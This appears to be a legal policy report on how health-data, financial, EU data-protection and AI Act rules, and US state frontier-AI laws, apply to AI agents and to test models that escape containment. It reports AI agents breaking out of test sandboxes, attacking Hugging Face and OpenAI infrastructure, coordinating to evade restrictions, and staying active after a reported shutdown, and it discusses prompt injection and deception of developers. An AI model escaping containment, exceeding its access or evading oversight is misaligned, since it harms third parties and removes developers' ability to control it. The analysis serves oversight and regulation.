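The guidance on agents is voluntary, but hospitals, lenders and power companies have had binding security duties for years. Most of those duties apply to anything with access to a sensitive system, so a hospital that connects an agent to its patient records already has to assess it, restrict it and log what it does. The duties fall on the organisation that holds the data or runs the service, and usually on its suppliers, but rarely on an outside developer whose agent breaks into the system.

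### Health data in the United States

The main American rules for health data come from HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. They bind "covered entities", meaning health plans, claims clearinghouses and most healthcare providers, and "business associates", the suppliers that handle patient data for them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rules, and state attorneys general can also sue.

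HIPAA's Security Rule, listed in the eCFR as *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires the organisations it covers to restrict electronic health information to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. That wording is more than 20 years old, and it applies to an AI agent as written. The rule also requires an accurate and thorough risk analysis, measures that reduce the risks to a "reasonable and appropriate level", and mechanisms that record and examine system activity.

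The Security Rule leaves a lot to judgement. An organisation may take account of its size, the cost of a measure and the probability of harm. Some specifications, including the procedure for granting a program access, are "addressable", meaning an organisation can adopt an equivalent measure, or none if that is reasonable, as long as it documents why.

A federal appeals court has also read the rule narrowly. In 2021 it threw out a $4.3 million penalty against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which had lost unencrypted devices holding patient data. The court reasoned that the rule required a mechanism for encryption, and the centre had one, even though staff had not used it on every device. A hospital with a working access system could similarly argue that one agent getting past it does not prove a violation. The hospital would find it harder to defend a risk analysis that omitted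 the agent.

HHS proposed a much stricter version in January 2025. According to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, the update would make nearly all specifications compulsory and require a technology inventory, multi-factor login, yearly penetration tests and network segmentation. Segmentation, which divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest, would probably do the most to contain an agent.

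HHS has moved its target date for the update from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), and the law firm suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. More than 100 healthcare organisations asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). HHS finished a revision of HIPAA's Privacy Rule in November 2026, but National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) notes that the revision leaves the Security Rule unchanged.

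HHS's proposed update, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), states that a risk analysis of an AI tool must consider the type and amount of patient data the tool accesses, who receives that data, and who receives the output. This is HHS's reading of the current rule, so it does not depend on the update.

Mondaq's *HIPAA In The Age Of AI* reports that HHS, in guidance updated in July 2026, calls a third-party AI chatbot on a provider's patient portal a clear example of a business associate if its services involve patient data. An agent that also acts on the data would be at least as clear a case.

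### A hospital's scheduling agent

Suppose an American hospital buys an agent to book follow-up appointments. The agent reads patient records, changes the appointment calendar and messages patients. It runs on the supplier's servers and uses a model from a separate developer.

The hospital has to start with the risk analysis. It needs to establish which records the agent could open, what it could change, and where the data goes. Mondaq suggests asking whether an agent can write to a system or only read from it, and which actions need human approval. The hospital should also consider prompt injection, because the model will read patients' replies, which come from outside.

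Under the Privacy Rule's "minimum necessary" standard, a hospital must restrict the use of patient data to what the job requires. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that the hospital's policies must identify who needs access, to which types of information and on what conditions. The eCFR text refers here to people in the hospital's "workforce", which does not include an agent. It is sensible to treat the agent as a separate category and give it roughly what a booking clerk would have: names, contact details, the clinic, the type of appointment and its urgency. It has no obvious need for clinical notes.

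The hospital should enforce this through the interface that supplies the data, rather than by instructing the agent, so that a request for a clinical note fails.

HHS proposed an exception to the minimum necessary standard for some disclosures made to coordinate care, but National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* indicates that the department dropped it in November 2026 after commenters warned that it would erode patients' trust. That weakens a supplier's argument that follow-up appointments deserve wider access because they are part of coordinating care.

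The Security Rule requires a unique name or number for each user, so the agent should not use a receptionist's login. A useful log would show each record the agent opened and the appointment it was working on at the time. The rule also requires staff to review these logs regularly.

The supplier is a business associate and needs a written contract. HHS requires the contract to describe the permitted uses of the data and to oblige the supplier to safeguard it. Under the Security Rule, the supplier must also promise to report any security incident it becomes aware of and to bind its subcontractors to the same terms. The model's developer counts as a subcontractor if it receives patient data. Jordan Cohen, a lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *Key HIPAA compliance considerations for agentic AI tools*, says this is tricky because so many business associates are behind an AI system.

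The hospital could have fewer contracts to manage if it ran the agent on its own machines. HHS advises that merely selling software does not make a vendor a business associate if the vendor has no access to patient data. But the hospital would then have nobody to share its duties under HIPAA.

Suppose the agent opens the psychiatric notes of 2,000 patients to judge how urgent some appointments are. If the hospital had given it access to every record, the agent bypassed no restriction, and the violation is the hospital's decision to grant that access. If the agent bypassed a restriction, the event is also a security incident, which the hospital must respond to and document.

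The hospital must then decide whether to tell the patients. HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule presumes that an impermissible use of patient data is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. To assess that probability, the hospital considers factors such as how sensitive the data was, who received it, whether anyone viewed or acquired it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. If the logs show that the notes stayed on systems covered by the contracts and that the supplier deleted its copies, the hospital could reasonably decide not to notify the patients and record why.

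It would be much worse off if the notes had gone to a model developer with no contract, or if the logs could not show where the notes went. It would then probably have to notify the patients within 60 days of discovering the breach, and HHS at the same time, because at least 500 people were affected. In the worst cases, penalties can reach about $2 million a year for repeated violations of one provision. None of that money goes to the patients, who cannot sue under HIPAA itself. Congress told HHS in 2009 to design a way to share penalties with people harmed, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that a proposal is now due in November 2027.

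### Financial firms and the FTC's security cases

The Safeguards Rule covers financial firms under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, such as mortgage lenders, tax preparers and some car dealers. Banks answer to their own regulators. eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* requires a firm to limit each authorised user to the customer information needed for their duties. Least privilege, which the Five Eyes guidance only recommends, is therefore already binding on these firms.

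The rule is harder to apply to AI agents than HIPAA's. It defines an "authorized user" as an employee, contractor, agent, customer or "other person", and "agent" here has its older meaning, someone who acts for the firm. Read literally, then, the rule has no category for software with its own login. A firm could treat its AI agent as a tool of the employee who runs it, and give it no more access than that employee's duties justify. Even if a regulator rejected that reading, the firm would still have to cover the agent in its risk assessment, test the security of software it buys, and require its suppliers by contract to protect the data.

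A firm must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without their authorisation. Under the rule, unauthorised access counts as acquisition unless the firm has reliable evidence that the information was not acquired. As with the hospital, whether the firm has anything to report could depend on whether it has good logs of an agent's activity.

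Section 5 of the FTC Act also gives the FTC a general power over unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The agency has used this power against companies with poor security for two decades. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham argued that it was the victim of a crime, but in 2015 a federal appeals court held that this did not protect it from an FTC claim.

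The FTC's case against Uber most closely resembles the problems with agents. The agency alleged that Uber had let all its engineers and programs share one key that gave full administrative powers over a store of personal data. An engineer posted the key publicly, and an intruder used it in 2014. OpenAI's shared credential was a similar weakness, although it did not give access to consumers' data.

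Most of these cases settle, so they show what the FTC considers unreasonable more than what a court would. LabMD, a medical testing company, litigated instead, and in 2018 an appeals court struck down the FTC's order because it required "reasonable" security without saying what LabMD had to do. An order about agents would need more specific terms, such as separate credentials for every agent or a test of the network boundary before each run.

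### The European rules

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in every sector. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk" from controllers, which decide why and how to use the data, and from processors, which handle it for them. The security required depends partly on cost and the state of the art, and includes regular tests of whether the measures work. A European hospital that used a scheduling agent would be the controller, and the agent's supplier would normally be a processor, under a contract similar to the American one.

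In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove a violation of Article 32 of the GDPR. It also held that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. A hospital that could not show what limits it had placed on an AI agent would struggle to prove this.

Excessive access can also violate the law even if no attack occurs. In 2018 Portugal's data protection authority fined a hospital €400,000 after finding 985 active doctor accounts for 296 doctors. A regulator could easily apply the same reasoning to an agent that can open every patient's file. Fines for violating Article 32 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

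NIS2, a directive that EU countries implement through national law, covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health. These organisations must manage risks from all hazards, control access and check the security of their direct suppliers. A power company that lets an agent adjust its equipment therefore has to plan for the agent's mistakes as well as attackers. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable for failures.

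The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets more detailed rules for financial firms. A bank must restrict access to what "legitimate and approved functions" require, keep a register of its technology contracts and include required terms in them. It remains fully responsible when a supplier's agent does the work. DORA also lets supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. The first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This oversight covers the services they provide to financial firms, so it would not extend to Google's tests of an unreleased model.

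The American and European laws differ most in how quickly they require a first notice:

| Law | Who must give notice | First notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIPAA | Healthcare organisations | To patients within 60 days of discovery |
| Safeguards Rule | Financial firms under the FTC | To the FTC within 30 days of discovery, for 500 or more consumers |
| GDPR | Controllers of personal data | To the data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
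| NIS2 | Operators of essential and important services | To the national authority or response team within 24 hours, for a significant incident |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | To the financial supervisor within 4 hours of classing an incident as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to breaches that pose a high risk.

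### When the intruder is another company's agent

All of these deadlines apply to the organisation that was attacked and run from when it learns of the breach or, under HIPAA, can also run from when it should have learned of it. A 4-hour deadline has no effect while only the developer knows of the breach, which in the Medicare case was about a month.

Suppose a developer's test agent escapes and copies records from the same American hospital. The hospital has to investigate, notify its patients and report to HHS, which may then ask whether the hospital's risk analysis was adequate. The developer was doing no work for the hospital, so it is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. HIPAA therefore does not require it to warn the hospital or do anything else for it.

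HHS normally takes enforcement action against the victim of an attack. Hackers and other computer incidents accounted for 313 of the 338 large health data breaches reported in 2026 by the time of a September conference, according to National Law Review's *Federal Regulatory Views on Cybersecurity and AI Amidst a Growing Threat Landscape*. Between April and July, HHS announced settlements of six ransomware investigations, including with a health system and a health plan. Pursuing the victim is defensible when the intruder is a criminal abroad, because the hospital controls its own defences and is the only party a regulator can reach. It is harder to justify when a regulator could also reach the intruder.

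A developer that also sells services to the hospital might have a contractual duty to warn it. The HIPAA terms require a business associate to report any security incident "of which it becomes aware", and the definition of an incident is not limited to the associate's own systems. On that wording, a developer whose research agent broke into the hospital's records would have to tell the hospital. It is uncertain whether a court would read a service contract so broadly.

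Section 5 of the FTC Act also covers companies that don't hold the data. The FTC could argue that running hacking tests without reliable isolation is an unfair practice, but it would have to show substantial injury to consumers. That would be easier with stolen patient records than with the Hugging Face intrusion, where much of the harm fell on companies. Such a case would also be new, since the FTC's security cases have generally concerned data a company held or products it sold.

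The GDPR might also apply to the developer in another way. If an agent copies personal data into the developer's systems, the developer could be the controller of that copy and would then need a lawful basis for holding it. It might also have to inform the people concerned, usually within a month. The developer would argue that it never decided to collect the data, and an American company testing a model in the United States would also dispute that the GDPR applied. Even if it did apply, any duty to inform would be owed to the people in the records, not to the hospital, so the hospital could still find out after they did.

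## The EU AI Act: does it cover a model that escapes during testing?

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on the companies that develop the most capable AI models, which the data security laws rarely do. Whether those duties cover an escape during testing depends largely on a research exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before its developer places it on the market, which means first supplying it commercially in the EU. But one of the Act's main duties covers risks that come from a model's "development". The European Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's intrusions, and it will have to take a position on this conflict if it brings a case against either.

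### The four duties in Article 55

The strictest rules for developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that the European Commission is reviewing. Article 55 gives the providers of such models four duties, which have applied since August 2025:

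- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the development, release or use of the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

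Article 55 does not mention containment, so a regulator would have to treat poor containment as a failure to mitigate risk. The cybersecurity duty fits less well because its main purpose is to protect the model from theft and intrusion, and a developer could do that fully while still letting an agent attack a third party's server.

The Act's duty to evaluate means that a developer cannot skip testing to avoid the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic were running roughly the kind of test that the Act requires. That is a fair reason for a regulator to be lenient about their decision to test, but it doesn't excuse how they ran the tests.

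### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

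*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Each signatory writes a framework covering the models it is developing as well as those it sells or uses. In it, the signatory defines measurable levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires, with a safety margin in case the safeguards fail. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the signatory may not proceed with its development, release or use until it has reduced them. On its face, this commitment can stop work on a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

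Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In July, OpenAI's agents worked together to evade restrictions for days, and staff found one version of the research model still running after they had reported it shut down. OpenAI could still stop the agents once it found them, so the episode is better described as evidence of the risk than as complete loss of control.

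The Code's security commitment requires each signatory to name the attackers it is defending against, including insiders, and to protect its models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The detailed measures include sandboxes, mainly to stop a model from copying out its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The intrusion into Hugging Face was a different problem because the agents attacked another company without taking their weights. Their later attack on OpenAI's systems is closer to what the commitment covers because they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

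The reporting deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Consequence | Initial report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

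The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. Anthropic had identified its first six runs by 24 July and would have had until 29 July. OpenAI went public on 21 July and Anthropic on 30 July, and Commission officials told reporters that both had informed them beforehand, according to The Indian Express. Those briefings may not have counted as initial reports, which have to cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response.

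These deadlines do not help when detection is slow, as it was with Anthropic's January intrusion.

### What makes an incident serious

The five-day deadline has a weak basis in the Act. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by four kinds of result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach is not on this list, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. The law therefore seems to require a report of a breach only if it leads to one of the four results.

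Fundamental rights is probably the most promising of the four in the Hugging Face case. The agents took users' private data, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The Commission would still have to identify an obligation that somebody infringed. It could also argue that the cost of rebuilding systems was serious harm to property, though that phrase fits physical damage better. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

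OpenAI's filings show how little guidance the threshold gives. In September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report about the German wiki where its agents had exchanged messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* counts roughly 18,000 posts over two months and notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Commission would not give the filing date, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay.

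*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that a company may file a report when it is unsure whether one is required, because the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report that month on a security incident involving RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

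Hennis also points to near misses, which the Act never mentions. Under the Code, a signatory must reassess its framework after near misses that suggest a model's risks are no longer acceptable. If the May and June escapes at OpenAI count as near misses, the Code probably required OpenAI to reassess its framework before the July attack. This seems a better basis for criticising OpenAI than the reporting deadline, which the company may well have met.

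### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity before a model's release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 3(63) repeats the exclusion in its definition of a general-purpose model, leaving out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. On a literal reading, an unreleased model is therefore not legally a general-purpose model, and its developer is not yet its provider.

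Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this reading by stating that providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market. The exemption also has a sensible purpose. The legislators wanted to leave research free, and most experimental models never affect anyone outside the laboratory.

The word "development" in Article 55 supports the view that the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Under Recital 115, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a provider should also report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". If these duties began only at release, a developer would have to mitigate the risks of development after they had passed. At least one other duty in the Act can begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and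 it may learn this before training ends.

The Code is more explicit. According to Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognise that they should manage risks during development "before and after a model has been placed on the market".

A developer has good replies to most of these arguments. Companies keep developing their models after release, so "development" in Article 55 could refer only to that later work. The EU's Court of Justice has also long held that a recital cannot override an article, and a voluntary code cannot extend a statute. The notification duty shows that legislators could write a rule for unreleased models when they wanted one, which is arguably a reason not to read other such rules into the Act.

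Under Article 2(8), the exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this does not seem to help the Commission here. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. Anthropic's test range was connected to the real internet, but Anthropic believed that its models were offline. The Medicare agent comes closer to this definition because OpenAI deliberately let it work on live websites, but OpenAI was training it, not checking its conformity.

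The Commission may try to avoid the conflict by focusing on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers because they sell other models with systemic risk. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, a company that sells advanced models must also manage the risks of the research behind them. The theory is strongest when the research contributes to a product and much weaker when the research is unrelated to one.

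### An unreleased research model

OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. There are two main arguments that the Act covers it anyway.

The Act may cover an unreleased model that its developer uses internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as being on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception for purely internal use does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer whose unreleased model wrote the code for its commercial service could therefore owe duties for that model.

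This rule is harder to apply to a model that is only being tested. The Commission could argue that the test affected people's rights, because agents took private data that probably included Europeans' data. But every developer runs its unreleased models to study them, and if that counted as placing them on the market, the research exemption would cover very little.

The other argument depends on how OpenAI built the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as a single model throughout its life. If OpenAI made the research model by further training a model it already sold, the two could count as one model that is already on the market. If the research model had its own pre-training run, this argument fails. The AI Office can demand the information needed to determine how the model was trained.

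Neither distinction changes the harm to Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that transparency laws should give governments more insight into models that are not public, because developers will usually have their most capable models before the public does and may run them with fewer safeguards. This is a strong argument for changing the law, but it is less persuasive as an interpretation of the current Act, because the exemption is plainly worded. A court would probably find that Article 55 does not cover a separately trained research model used only in tests.

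### A released model with its safeguards off

The exemption in Article 2(8) covers activity before a model's release, so it does not apply to tests that a company runs afterwards, even on its own machines. If OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, Article 55 applied to it when a version with reduced safeguards took part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The classifiers are separate programs, and switching them off leaves the model unchanged. This weakens the argument OpenAI could make that customers never received the version it tested. Under the Code, the version of a model with the fewest safeguards also counts as a version of the same model, and signatories should let independent evaluators test it.

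OpenAI's better argument is that GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in the intrusion. The Commission would struggle to show that poor management of this model's risks caused all of it. The argument is weaker against a duty to report, because the Code's deadlines apply even when a model's involvement was indirect.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested in January and later released, is an intermediate case. The exemption, if read literally, covered the January test. After the release, Anthropic had continuing duties for the model. The Code requires a signatory to update its safety report when a near miss or new evidence undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. An intrusion that the company discovers after release could be such evidence, even if it happened before release.

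Even when the Act covers a model, the Commission has to prove that the developer broke a duty. Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level, and a single intrusion may cause much less than large-scale harm. The Commission would have a stronger argument if it focused on what could have happened, such as tampering with the models and software that Hugging Face distributes. OpenAI's knowledge of the May and June escapes would be important evidence that it should have taken this risk seriously. For Anthropic, the corresponding evidence is that nobody checked whether the test range was offline.

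### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers must address. The AI Office also opened a secure channel for employees to report violations, which could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff knew of earlier escapes.

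By the end of August, the Commission had made its first requests for information under the new powers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests went to selected developers, which the Commission did not name, and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had said a few days earlier that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which is close to asking for proof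 of containment.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received their replies on 24 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected European companies, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessments.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened proceedings. Opening proceedings would not be a finding that either company broke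 the law.

The AI Office has three main powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as increasingly severe. The Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to comply, mitigate a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. Ordering withdrawal would achieve nothing against a research model that was never on the market. Requiring the provider to isolate its test environments better would be more useful, if the Commission can establish that the Act covers those environments.

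The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so only if the infringement was intentional or negligent, so it would have to examine how careful the company was. Some fines do not depend on the research exemption in the same way. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

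Timing is also a problem, because the duties in Article 55 already applied when the intrusions took place, but the power to fine for breaking them did not. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that fining them for what happened before 2 August would be an unlawful retroactive penalty. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after that date. OpenAI's agent got past the internet restrictions on 20 September, within the enforcement period, though it did little harm and may have been running on another unreleased model.

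### The separate duties for high-risk systems

The Act has another set of duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and safety functions in the power supply. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it and stop it. Article 15 requires the system to be robust against errors and protected against attackers who try to alter its behaviour. Article 73 will require providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains.

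These duties depend on a system's intended use, so they would not normally cover an agent taking a hacking test. They could cover an agent that a power company uses to keep its equipment within safe limits. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, the power company's main duties to control its agent come from NIS2 and other existing security law.

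## State and federal rules for US developers: published plans, incident reports and audits

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of the most advanced AI models whether or not a model has reached the market, which avoids the dispute over the EU's research exemption. California's law, the only one in force in July 2026, therefore probably covered the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. But it did not clearly require OpenAI to report the intrusion, because the states define a reportable incident mainly by deaths, injuries and very large losses. There is no comparable federal statute, but six companies have made voluntary promises to the White House, the first of which are due on 31 December.

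### Who the state laws cover

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315. Some of SB 315's duties, including a yearly audit, start only in 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

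All three laws use the same two thresholds. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes the operations used to train any earlier model the developer built on, so the count for a research version of a large commercial model includes the commercial model's training. A "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to large ones.

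A company that only tests or uses someone else's model has no duties under these laws. Irregular, the contractor behind Anthropic's test range, would therefore have none unless it had trained a frontier model itself.

New York's law is also limited geographically to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that SB 53 has no such express limit. A commercial model will almost always operate in New York, but an unreleased model trained and tested entirely in California might fall outside the law.

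### What the published framework must cover

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The three statutes list the same ten topics for the framework. The topic closest to containment is the risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The cybersecurity topic covers protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering but, like its European counterpart, does little to protect outsiders whom a model might attack.

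The developer must address each of these topics but chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which should make it easier for the state to reject a framework that states only good intentions.

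None of the statutes defines "internal use". OpenAI ran its hacking test on its own systems, which fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase, though a developer could argue that studying a model is different from using it. That argument is stronger for Anthropic's tests, which ran in a contractor's environment.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could learn of a test escape this way even if the escape itself is not reportable. But the duty covers only assessments the developer has made, and the summaries are confidential.

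### The definitions

In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

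- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share value does not count. The definition also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

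A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these:

- **Weights:** unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

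### Is an intrusion without injury reportable?

Suppose an unreleased frontier model gets out of its sandbox during a hacking test, enters another company's servers, and copies customer data and source code. Nobody is hurt, and the other company spends $5 million on investigation and repairs.

The incident doesn't fit the weights category because the model took the victim's data, and its own weights stayed where they were. Even if the model had copied another AI developer's weights, the incident wouldn't qualify, because nobody died or was injured. It doesn't fit the loss-of-control category for the same reason, even though the developer had arguably lost control of the model for a time.

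The incident comes closer to meeting the definition of catastrophic harm, because the list of dangerous conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But the victim's $5 million is only half of one percent of the $1 billion financial threshold. The stolen code might be worth far more, but the victim still has its own copy, so it is hard to say how much property it has lost.

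The category refers to "harm" without setting a minimum, but it would be a strained reading for a regulator to argue that any harm is enough once a model has done the dangerous thing. The size of the result makes the risk catastrophic, so a risk of a billion-dollar loss has not materialised when the loss is $5 million. LawAI, a think tank that tested the Hugging Face breach against the California definition, ruled out all three of these categories. It also called $1 billion an exceptionally high bar for a low-cost duty to report.

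The remaining possibility is deception, which requires no injury or financial loss but has several elements, all of which the incident must satisfy. Using a false identity or hiding activity from a monitor is probably deceptive, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously so. The model must also direct the deception at its own developer. Logging in to a victim's systems with a stolen password does not meet this requirement, because it deceives the victim instead.

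SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations seems narrower than KQED reports. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's own controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well agents could exploit flaws in assigned targets. The exclusion better fits an earlier test that KQED describes, in which a researcher dared an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from its sandbox and report back. Mythos succeeded, then went beyond the task by finding a way onto the open internet. The test was meant to elicit the escape, but arguably not the further steps.

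The remaining element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is a matter of judgement. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a regulator could point to the agents' broad control of a platform that distributes software to many other developers. LawAI thinks the breach may have met one or more elements of the deception category, but finds it far less clear that it met them all.

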